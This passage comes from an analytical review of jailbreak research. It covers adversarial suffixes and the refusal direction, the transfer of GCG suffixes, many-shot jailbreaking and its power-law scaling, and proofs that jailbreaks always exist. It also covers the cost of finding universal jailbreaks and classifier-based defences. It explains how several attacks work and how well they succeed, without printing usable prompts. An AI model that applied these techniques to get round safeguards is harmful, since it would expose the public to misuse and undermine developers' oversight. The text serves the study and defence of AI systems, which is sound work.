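The researchers then tested one adversarial suffix on Qwen 1.8B Chat. Harmful requests strongly activated the refusal direction just before the reply, and a random suffix made little difference. With the adversarial suffix, the activation was about as weak as for harmless requests. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction shifted their attention from the request to the suffix.

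The model may still recognize that a request is harmful when a suffix is attached. Arditi and colleagues are unsure what the direction represents, and they cite earlier work in which suffixes barely changed a model's internal representation of harmfulness. The suffix may instead stop the model's recognition of harm from leading to a refusal, much as prefilling did in Kwon's experiments.

One suffix on one small model is limited evidence, but Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) found a similar pattern across many more suffixes in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. They built 1,200 suffixes on Gemma2-2B, each for a single request. When they blocked the few formatting tokens between the prompt and the reply from attending to the suffix, nearly every jailbreak failed. With the same tokens blocked, most failed even when the researchers wrote the reply's agreeing opening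 themselves, so the suffix does more than produce that opening.

The suffixes that worked on more requests also tended to dominate attention more (a moderate correlation of 0.55). When the researchers rewarded dominance during the search, they found more universal suffixes without extra computation. As a defence, they damped the strongest 1% of attention contributions from the user's text. This cut the success rate from 60% to between 9% and 24% on three models, and lowered scores on tests of usefulness by about two percentage points or less. But they had built the suffixes before adding the defence, and an attacker who searched against the damped model might do better.

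Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, built 10,000 suffixes on each of four open models. A suffix transferred better to new requests if it pushed activations further away from the refusal direction. Whether the new request resembled the original in meaning mattered much less. This helps to explain how one string of gibberish can work for requests about both weapons and fraud, because it acts on refusal whatever the topic. Suffixes built on Llama 3.2, which is harder to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen 2.5 than Qwen suffixes did on Llama.

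### Transfer to newer models

Suffixes built on open models now transfer poorly to most of the commercial models researchers have tested. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) allowed 15 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests, with the models' reasoning switched off. GCG suffixes still succeeded on 99% of requests to GPT-3.5, but on only 15% to GPT-4o, compared with 7% for the plain requests. On Claude Sonnet 4 they succeeded on 2%, below the 5% for the plain requests.

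These models were not robust in general. With 36 attempts, an attack that disguises the request inside another task succeeded on 98% of requests for GPT-4o and 60% for Claude Sonnet 4. The Adaptive attack, which combines an optimised suffix with a handwritten template, reached 44% on Claude Sonnet 4 but only 9% on GPT-4o. So a suffix may still be useful as one part of an attack.

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, tested whether such attacks transfer to slightly newer models. They used GCG to build strings around planted instructions, such as an order to send an e-mail, and kept the strings that worked at least some of the time on the small open model Qwen3-4B. These strings succeeded 22–36% of the time on larger Qwen3 models, but less than 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.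 Because the attacks were prompt injections, the results are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks.

Hofer and colleagues also give reason to doubt that GCG is the best use of an attacker's computation. In one comparison, choosing the swaps at random worked about as well as choosing them by gradient. A method in which one language model writes and revises the planted instructions succeeded about 45% of the time on Qwen3-4B, compared with 24% for GCG, and took less computing time. The same method succeeded just under 5% of the time against GPT-5.

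Researchers are still improving GCG. *SlotGCG* (Jeong, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) spreads the optimised tokens through the request instead of putting them all at the end, which raised success rates by 14% on average. The newest models in the transfer tests date from 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. An attacker who can run an automated search against the target itself, as in Boundary Point Jailbreaking, doesn't need transfer.

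### Filling the prompt with examples

Many-shot jailbreaking relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. For example, a model that has just read a list of English words with their French translations will translate the next word. Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), gave models long invented dialogues in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, and put the real request at the end. The attack doesn't require gradients or nonsensical text.

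The attack became practical when context windows grew. During 2023, the longest prompt a model could accept grew from about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, to as many as 10 million. On Claude 2.0, five examples had no effect, but 256 worked consistently on tasks ranging from insulting the user to giving violent or deceitful answers. On questions about malevolent personality traits, about 128 examples were enough for the attack to work on all five models tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 2.

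An attacker who wants dangerous information may not have examples of it to put in the prompt. Anil and colleagues tested whether the attack works without them by asking for help with deception and leaving deception out of the examples. It worked when the examples covered many other kinds of harm but failed when they covered only discrimination. The model seems to learn from varied examples, but not from narrow ones, that the assistant in the dialogue answers anything.

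### The power law

Anil and colleagues found that the attack strengthens predictably. For $n$ examples, the average negative log-probability of a harmful reply follows

$$L(n) = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K.$$

A lower $L$ means the harmful reply is more likely. $C$ sets how unlikely the reply is at the start, $\alpha$ sets how fast $L$ falls as examples are added, and $K$ is the lower limit on $L$, however many examples there are. If $K$ is zero, the relation is a straight line on logarithmic axes. Measuring $L$ can show that an attack is gaining strength while its success rate is still close to zero.

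The same kind of law held for harmless tasks, such as answering trivia and common-sense questions. This suggests that many-shot jailbreaking is ordinary in-context learning applied to harmful examples. If so, developers may struggle to remove the weakness without damaging a skill that users want. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster from examples than smaller ones, with a higher $\alpha$. As with Base64, the attack exploits an ability that is stronger in more capable models.

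### Why fine-tuning only delays the attack

Anil and colleagues tried ordinary safety training, then training aimed directly at the attack. For the latter, they fine-tuned a model to give harmless replies to prompts with up to ten bad examples, and also tried reinforcement learning on similar prompts. Both methods raised $C$ but left $\alpha$ essentially unchanged, with no significant change in $K$.

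An illustrative calculation shows what that means. Suppose that $K = 0$ and that the attack starts to work once $L$ falls to some threshold $L^\star$. The number of examples needed is then

$$n^\star = \left(\frac{C}{L^\star}\right)^{1/\alpha},$$

so doubling $C$ multiplies $n^\star$ by $2^{1/\alpha}$. If $\alpha = 0.5$, that is a factor of four, and an attack that used to need 64 examples now needs 256. Another doubling takes it to 1,024. However high $C$ goes, some finite number of examples is still enough. The delay is also shorter for a model that learns faster from examples. With $\alpha = 1$, doubling $C$ merely doubles the number needed.

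Increasing the number of examples an attack needs may be enough protection if the context window is bounded. An attack that needs 1,024 examples fails if the window holds at most 500. Anil and colleagues accept that this could work for such models, but they doubt that it will last. One reason is that other jailbreaks can partly offset the increase. When they combined the examples with an instruction to begin by agreeing, harmful replies became more likely at every length they tested. Adding a GCG suffix gave mixed results, perhaps because the suffix depends on its position in the prompt. Longer windows also weaken the protection. Going from 4,000 tokens to 10 million makes room for about 2,500 times as many examples, which at $\alpha = 0.5$ would cancel a fiftyfold increase in $C$.

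### Other defences

A lasting defence would have to lower $\alpha$ towards zero or raise the floor $K$. A provider can also alter the prompt before it reaches the model. Anil and colleagues placed a written warning about jailbreaks before and after the user's text, which cut the success rate of a 205-example attack on deception requests from 61% to 2%. Putting examples of refusals in front of the prompt reduced it only to 54%. The warning is easy to add, but the researchers didn't test whether it makes the model less useful. It might make a model treat a long prompt full of legitimate examples as a jailbreak.

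Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, got a better result from fine-tuning. (Panickssery had also worked on the original study.) They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples, a mix of ordinary conversations and attacks that end in a proper reply. They also simulated a provider that strips out the markers separating the user's turns from the model's, which forces an attacker to invent substitutes. With 48 bad examples in the prompt, the share of appropriate replies rose from about 55% to 98% on one set of harmful questions, and from under 5% to at least 97% on a set meant to elicit insults.

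Unlike Anil and colleagues, they found that fine-tuning flattened the curve itself, so that on three of their four datasets extra examples no longer made the bad reply more likely. They credit the invented markers in their training data, because without them the model did not generalise beyond its training set. The side effects were small. The model refused fewer harmless requests than before and learned just as well from harmless examples, although automated judges preferred the original model's style in ordinary conversation.

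Stripping the markers also prevented jailbreaks on three of the four datasets without fine-tuning. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that this was partly because a small model couldn't interpret the substitutes. If so, stripping would protect a stronger model less. In Anil and colleagues' tests on Claude 2.0, changing the markers left $\alpha$ much the same and seemed, if anything, to help the attack.

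The disagreement over fine-tuning remains unresolved, because Ackerman and Panickssery tested only one small model and kept their prompts within 8,192 tokens. On the one dataset where adding examples still helped the attacker, they project that jailbreaks would start working at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. That is four times their limit, but many models accept far longer prompts.

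## Whether robustness against jailbreaks is achievable

A claim that a model is robust can mean that no jailbreak exists. It can also mean that nobody can find a universal jailbreak for less than a certain amount of money or expert time, or that the trained model would resist jailbreaks without classifiers or monitoring around it. A system can meet one of these standards and fail the others. For example, a company could make universal jailbreaks very expensive to find by putting strong classifiers around a model whose own refusals are easy to get past. They would still be expensive to find even if someone proved that some jailbreak exists.

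### Proofs that a jailbreak always exists

Wolf and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe a model's output as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

$$P = w\,P_{\text{bad}} + (1-w)\,P_{\text{good}}.$$

Safety training makes $w$ small. But a prompt shifts the balance, because a model continues text in keeping with what came before. In simplified form, suppose that each sentence of the prompt is $e^{\delta}$ times likelier under $P_{\text{bad}}$ than under $P_{\text{good}}$. By Bayes' rule, the odds of bad behaviour after $n$ sentences are

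$$\frac{w}{1-w}\,e^{\delta n}.$$

A long enough prompt makes these odds large, however small $w$ is. If $w$ is one in a million and $\delta = 0.5$, about 28 sentences bring the odds to even. If safety training made $w$ a thousand times smaller, reaching even odds would require only about 14 more sentences.

The assumption that $w$ stays above zero is fairly safe, since a language model gives every possible token some probability. It is less certain that $\delta$ stays above zero sentence after sentence, or that a real model updates on its prompt as Bayes' rule would. Many-shot jailbreaking partly supports these last two assumptions, because extra examples keep making compliance more likely, but the effect follows a power law and grows more slowly than this formula predicts. There is also evidence against them, since extra examples mostly stopped helping the attacker once Ackerman and Panickssery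 had fine-tuned a small model.

In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) split a prompt into a concept, such as a tutorial on making a cake, and a query, which is the wording around it. The attacker may rewrite the query but not the concept. They assume that the concept alone determines which answers are possible, while the query affects only how probable each one is. Harmful answers appear in the pretraining data, and a bound on the model's error shows that a well-trained model will reproduce them when someone asks directly. They also assume that the model can still produce those answers after safety training. Under these assumptions, they prove that developers can't prevent jailbreaks, because training fails to concentrate the model's output on the safe answers.

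Su and colleagues' argument depends heavily on the assumption that harmful answers survive safety training. They support it with earlier experiments in which safety-trained models gave varied harmful answers when only the method of sampling the next token was changed. The assumption might not hold if a developer kept the harmful knowledge out of the model from the start. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests leading models, describes early evidence that removing certain harmful data before training can do this while preserving harmless skills. It is still unclear how precisely this can be done. Su and colleagues also propose a changed training objective that improved resistance to attacks on two standard benchmarks without making the model worse at conversation, so their own results show that there is room to improve.

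Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that any set of guardrails will miss some adversarial prompt. The last step looks weak, because the statement that his proof shows a checker cannot establish is about the length of the shortest program that could output a given prompt. A filter can block the prompt without knowing that length. For example, a filter that blocked every prompt would not miss any adversarial ones.

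These proofs concern whether a suitable prompt exists, not how hard it is for an attacker to find. Vassilev notes that his proof doesn't show attackers how to construct one, and he recommends that defenders keep searching for new adversarial prompts and updating their rules. The argument of Wolf and colleagues requires a prompt long enough to hold sufficient incriminating text, so it might not hold under a strict cap on length, although a cap of 28 sentences would also prevent most of the uses people buy modern models for. The proofs of Wolf and Su describe what the model is likely to output. They don't account for a separate classifier that checks the output before the user sees it, or for a company that closes the account after repeated attempts.

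### The precedent of image classifiers

Experience with image classifiers also gives reason to doubt that robustness is achievable. Researchers have studied adversarial examples against these classifiers for over a decade and have never eliminated them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, recall that variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences. Language models ought to be harder to defend, because an attacker can write anything, whereas an attacker on an image classifier usually has to keep the change to the picture too small for a person to notice.

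The history of image classifiers is a good reason to doubt that anyone will build a model with no jailbreaks, but a weaker reason to expect that jailbreaks will stay easy to find. Algorithms that needed little compute broke the defences of image classifiers more reliably than any person could. Against language models, Nasr and colleagues describe the automated attacks as slow, resource-intensive and routinely worse than expert humans.

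Nasr and colleagues then tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against two defences that add text to the prompt, a benchmark's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1%, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. In a competition with over 500 participants, people succeeded in every scenario the researchers set, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none.

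A defence's score against a fixed list of old attacks is a poor measure of how well it resists an attacker who knows the defence and adjusts to it. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computation because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. They also tested the defences one at a time. Their results are strong evidence against trusting any of these defences alone, but weaker evidence about several used together and monitored by a company's security staff.

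### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tests the claim about price directly. The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, largely from public sources, and combined them at random into 1,000 attacks. An experienced red-teamer combined them into another 500. The researchers tried these attacks on harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. An attack counts as universal if it works on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of these domains.

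The red-teamer's attacks were universal far more often than the random ones on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On Grok 4.5, 385 of the 500 expert attacks were universal, compared with 63 of the 1,000 random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 231 of the expert attacks and 18 of the random ones were universal. Neither set contained a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, or their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

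UK AISI measures effort in hours of expert time instead, and its testers adapt their attacks during testing. As of December 2025, it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. In February 2026 it published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, which reports what an automated search cost against two companies' classifiers. Anthropic's researchers later used the same search to test for a jailbreak tax. The Decoder covered UK AISI's tests of GPT-5.5.

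| Target | Tester and attack | Effort to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | Timm and colleagues, random combinations | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Same | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Same | none found; estimated at over $14,000 |
| Two leading systems released six months apart, biological misuse | UK AISI, human experts | 10 minutes for the earlier, over 7 hours for the later |
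| GPT-5.5, cyber misuse | UK AISI, according to The Decoder | 6 hours |
| Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers | UK AISI, automated search | about $330 and 660,000 queries |
| OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 | Same | about $210 and 800,000 queries |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls the result "a floor, not a clean bill of health". If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true share of working attacks could still be as high as about 0.3%. FAR.AI used this kind of reasoning to estimate the $14,000 figure, which is a lower bound on what an attacker would spend by drawing more combinations at random from the same toolkit. Someone using a better method might spend much less. Timm and colleagues left out every attack that adjusts itself to the target's responses, including Boundary Point Jailbreaking and GCG, because of the cost. Their automated judges also missed nearly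 a quarter of the jailbreaks that human labellers had confirmed, so an attack that worked on 90% of requests might score about 69% and fall short of the threshold.

The low dollar figures for UK AISI's search understate how difficult the attack was. They leave out months of research, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the method even with help. OpenAI had also exempted the accounts from bans, and an ordinary account would probably be banned after a long run of flagged queries. Both companies have since added protections against this particular attack.

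The results of jailbreak testing on GPT-5.6 depended heavily on the tester. Penligent, summarising OpenAI's system card, reports that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the ones it was told about, but UK AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones. FAR.AI ran its fixed set of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol after those repairs and found no jailbreaks. UK AISI's testers may also have had help that an ordinary attacker lacks. In earlier work on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave them prototypes of the safeguards, model versions with some guardrails removed, and access to the reasoning of its safety monitors.

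Still, going from 10 minutes to 7 hours is real progress, though it is uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk for FAR.AI, Davies described UK AISI tests in which a jailbreak for biological misuse took 5 hours and one for other harmful content took 10 minutes. UK AISI attributes most of the difference between systems to how much work companies put into their defences. In one public competition, general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness across models.

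### Adaptive attacks on single requests

Attackers who want one answer don't need a universal jailbreak. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests, with an uncensored open model as the attacker. In the strongest attack, tree search, the attacker writes several versions of a request, keeps the promising ones and rewrites them based on the replies. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models classified the reply as harmful.

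| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, all requests | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Tree search, only where the model replied | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| One persuasive rewording, all requests | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises such as ciphers and role-play | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |

The rates of 10–12% exclude every attempt that got an empty reply. Fable 5 answered only 56% of the attempts across tree search and persuasion, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8, and most of its advantage under tree search came from empty replies. Franco treats an empty reply as the model declining to engage, but a classifier behind the interface could also produce one, and the figures don't separate the two.

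These results are compatible with FAR.AI's. Franco counts a success when a prompt rewritten for one request works on that request, while FAR.AI looks for a single method that works on more than three-quarters of the requests in a domain. Franco's requests also cover insults, misinformation and copyright as well as weapons. On cybersecurity, which both studies cover, tree search succeeded on 0.6% of requests to Fable 5. Fixed disguises, the attacks in Franco's study most similar to FAR.AI's, almost never worked.

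Franco also found that the newest model, Fable 5.1, was the least robust of the three overall, mostly because persuasion attacks worked on it. The comparison is imperfect because Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1. On child-safety requests, however, tree search succeeded about half as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5, so robustness seems to have improved in some respects and worsened in others within one release.

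Gray Swan's figures for newer models are similar. In November 2026, single attempts to get help with biological weapons succeeded 2.9% of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% on Gemini 4 Neon. In a public competition that month, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. All of these rates are above zero, so none of these models is free of jailbreaks, but the rates don't measure how often a single jailbreak could be reused.

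### How much the trained model contributes

The best-documented safeguards around a model are Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which screen prompts and replies. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The classifiers reduced the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% with trained refusal alone to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. An earlier version had refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

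Nearly all of that model's protection against these prompts came from the classifiers. UK AISI formed a similar view of more recent systems. The classifiers had withstood over 3,700 hours of human red-teaming with only one fully successful attack. To get past the model's own refusals, UK AISI used a basic human-written jailbreak, and it describes such jailbreaks as much easier to develop than attacks on the classifiers. Once its search had also found a way past the classifiers, the average score for answers to a set of harmful biology questions rose from zero to 68%.

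Trained refusal may be catching up with the safeguards placed around models. OpenAI attributes GPT-5.6's gains to such safeguards, including classifiers that read the model's internal activations, but says that for GPT-6 Astra it invested further in the model itself. It reports that new robustness training made Astra significantly harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Astra handles unsafe requests better while refusing fewer harmless ones. These are OpenAI's own tests, and a reader can't tell from them how Astra would do without those safeguards, which we would need to know to judge whether training alone can be enough.

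The number of false alarms probably depends on the subject. Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make a pathogen more dangerous, so a classifier can block such questions without turning away many legitimate users. But much cybersecurity work looks the same whether the person asking is defending a system or attacking it. The increase of 0.38 points comes from classifiers that Sharma and colleagues aimed mainly at chemical weapons, and it shouldn't be applied to Fable 5, whose safeguards Anthropic admits many users have called overly broad.

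Defence in depth means using several layers of safeguards together. If an attack gets past trained refusal one time in ten and past a classifier one time in ten, and the two are independent, it gets past both one time in a hundred. But an attacker can work on each layer separately and combine the results, as UK AISI did. UK AISI recommends adding monitoring for suspicious patterns across many queries, since an automated search produces thousands of near-identical failures. Layers also cost money. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences, that many defences run the model several times or call a second model for every query, which slows the service for everyone.

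### Expensive to break, or fixable

Anthropic doubts that any developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and it expects people to find universal ones eventually. It aims to ensure that jailbreaks are either narrow or take a lot of resources to develop, and to catch the ones that succeed through monitoring. For this monitoring, Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, which it acknowledges hurts its relationship with customers.

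One objection is that an attacker may need only a narrow jailbreak, if it unlocks the one answer they want. Another is that once a skilled team has spent weeks developing a universal jailbreak, the team can post it online for others to use with no effort. Anthropic would presumably answer that it can then see the jailbreak and block it, which is plausible for a public post but less so for a method that a criminal group or a government keeps secret. The strategy also works only for models that a company hosts. According to UK AISI, open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones in late 2025. UK AISI therefore values strong safeguards mainly because they give defenders time to prepare for a capability before it becomes widely available.

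FAR.AI is more optimistic. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack, that other companies already run defences against each class, and that security today is "a choice, not a limit of technology". The two models that withstood its tests are good evidence for this. FAR.AI's optimism is notable because Gleave, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, was until recently fairly pessimistic about defences against misuse.

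But FAR.AI's claim covers only the attacks it tested, and Nasr and colleagues repeatedly broke defences that did well against known attacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that researchers consistently find new ones. A method of searching for jailbreaks is harder to fix than a single prompt, because the attacker can run the search again after one of its results is blocked. OpenAI now runs such searches itself. It used over 700,000 GPU hours to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 and planned to continue after release. UK AISI's testers still found some before launch, so even a search on that scale missed attacks that a few experts could find in hours.
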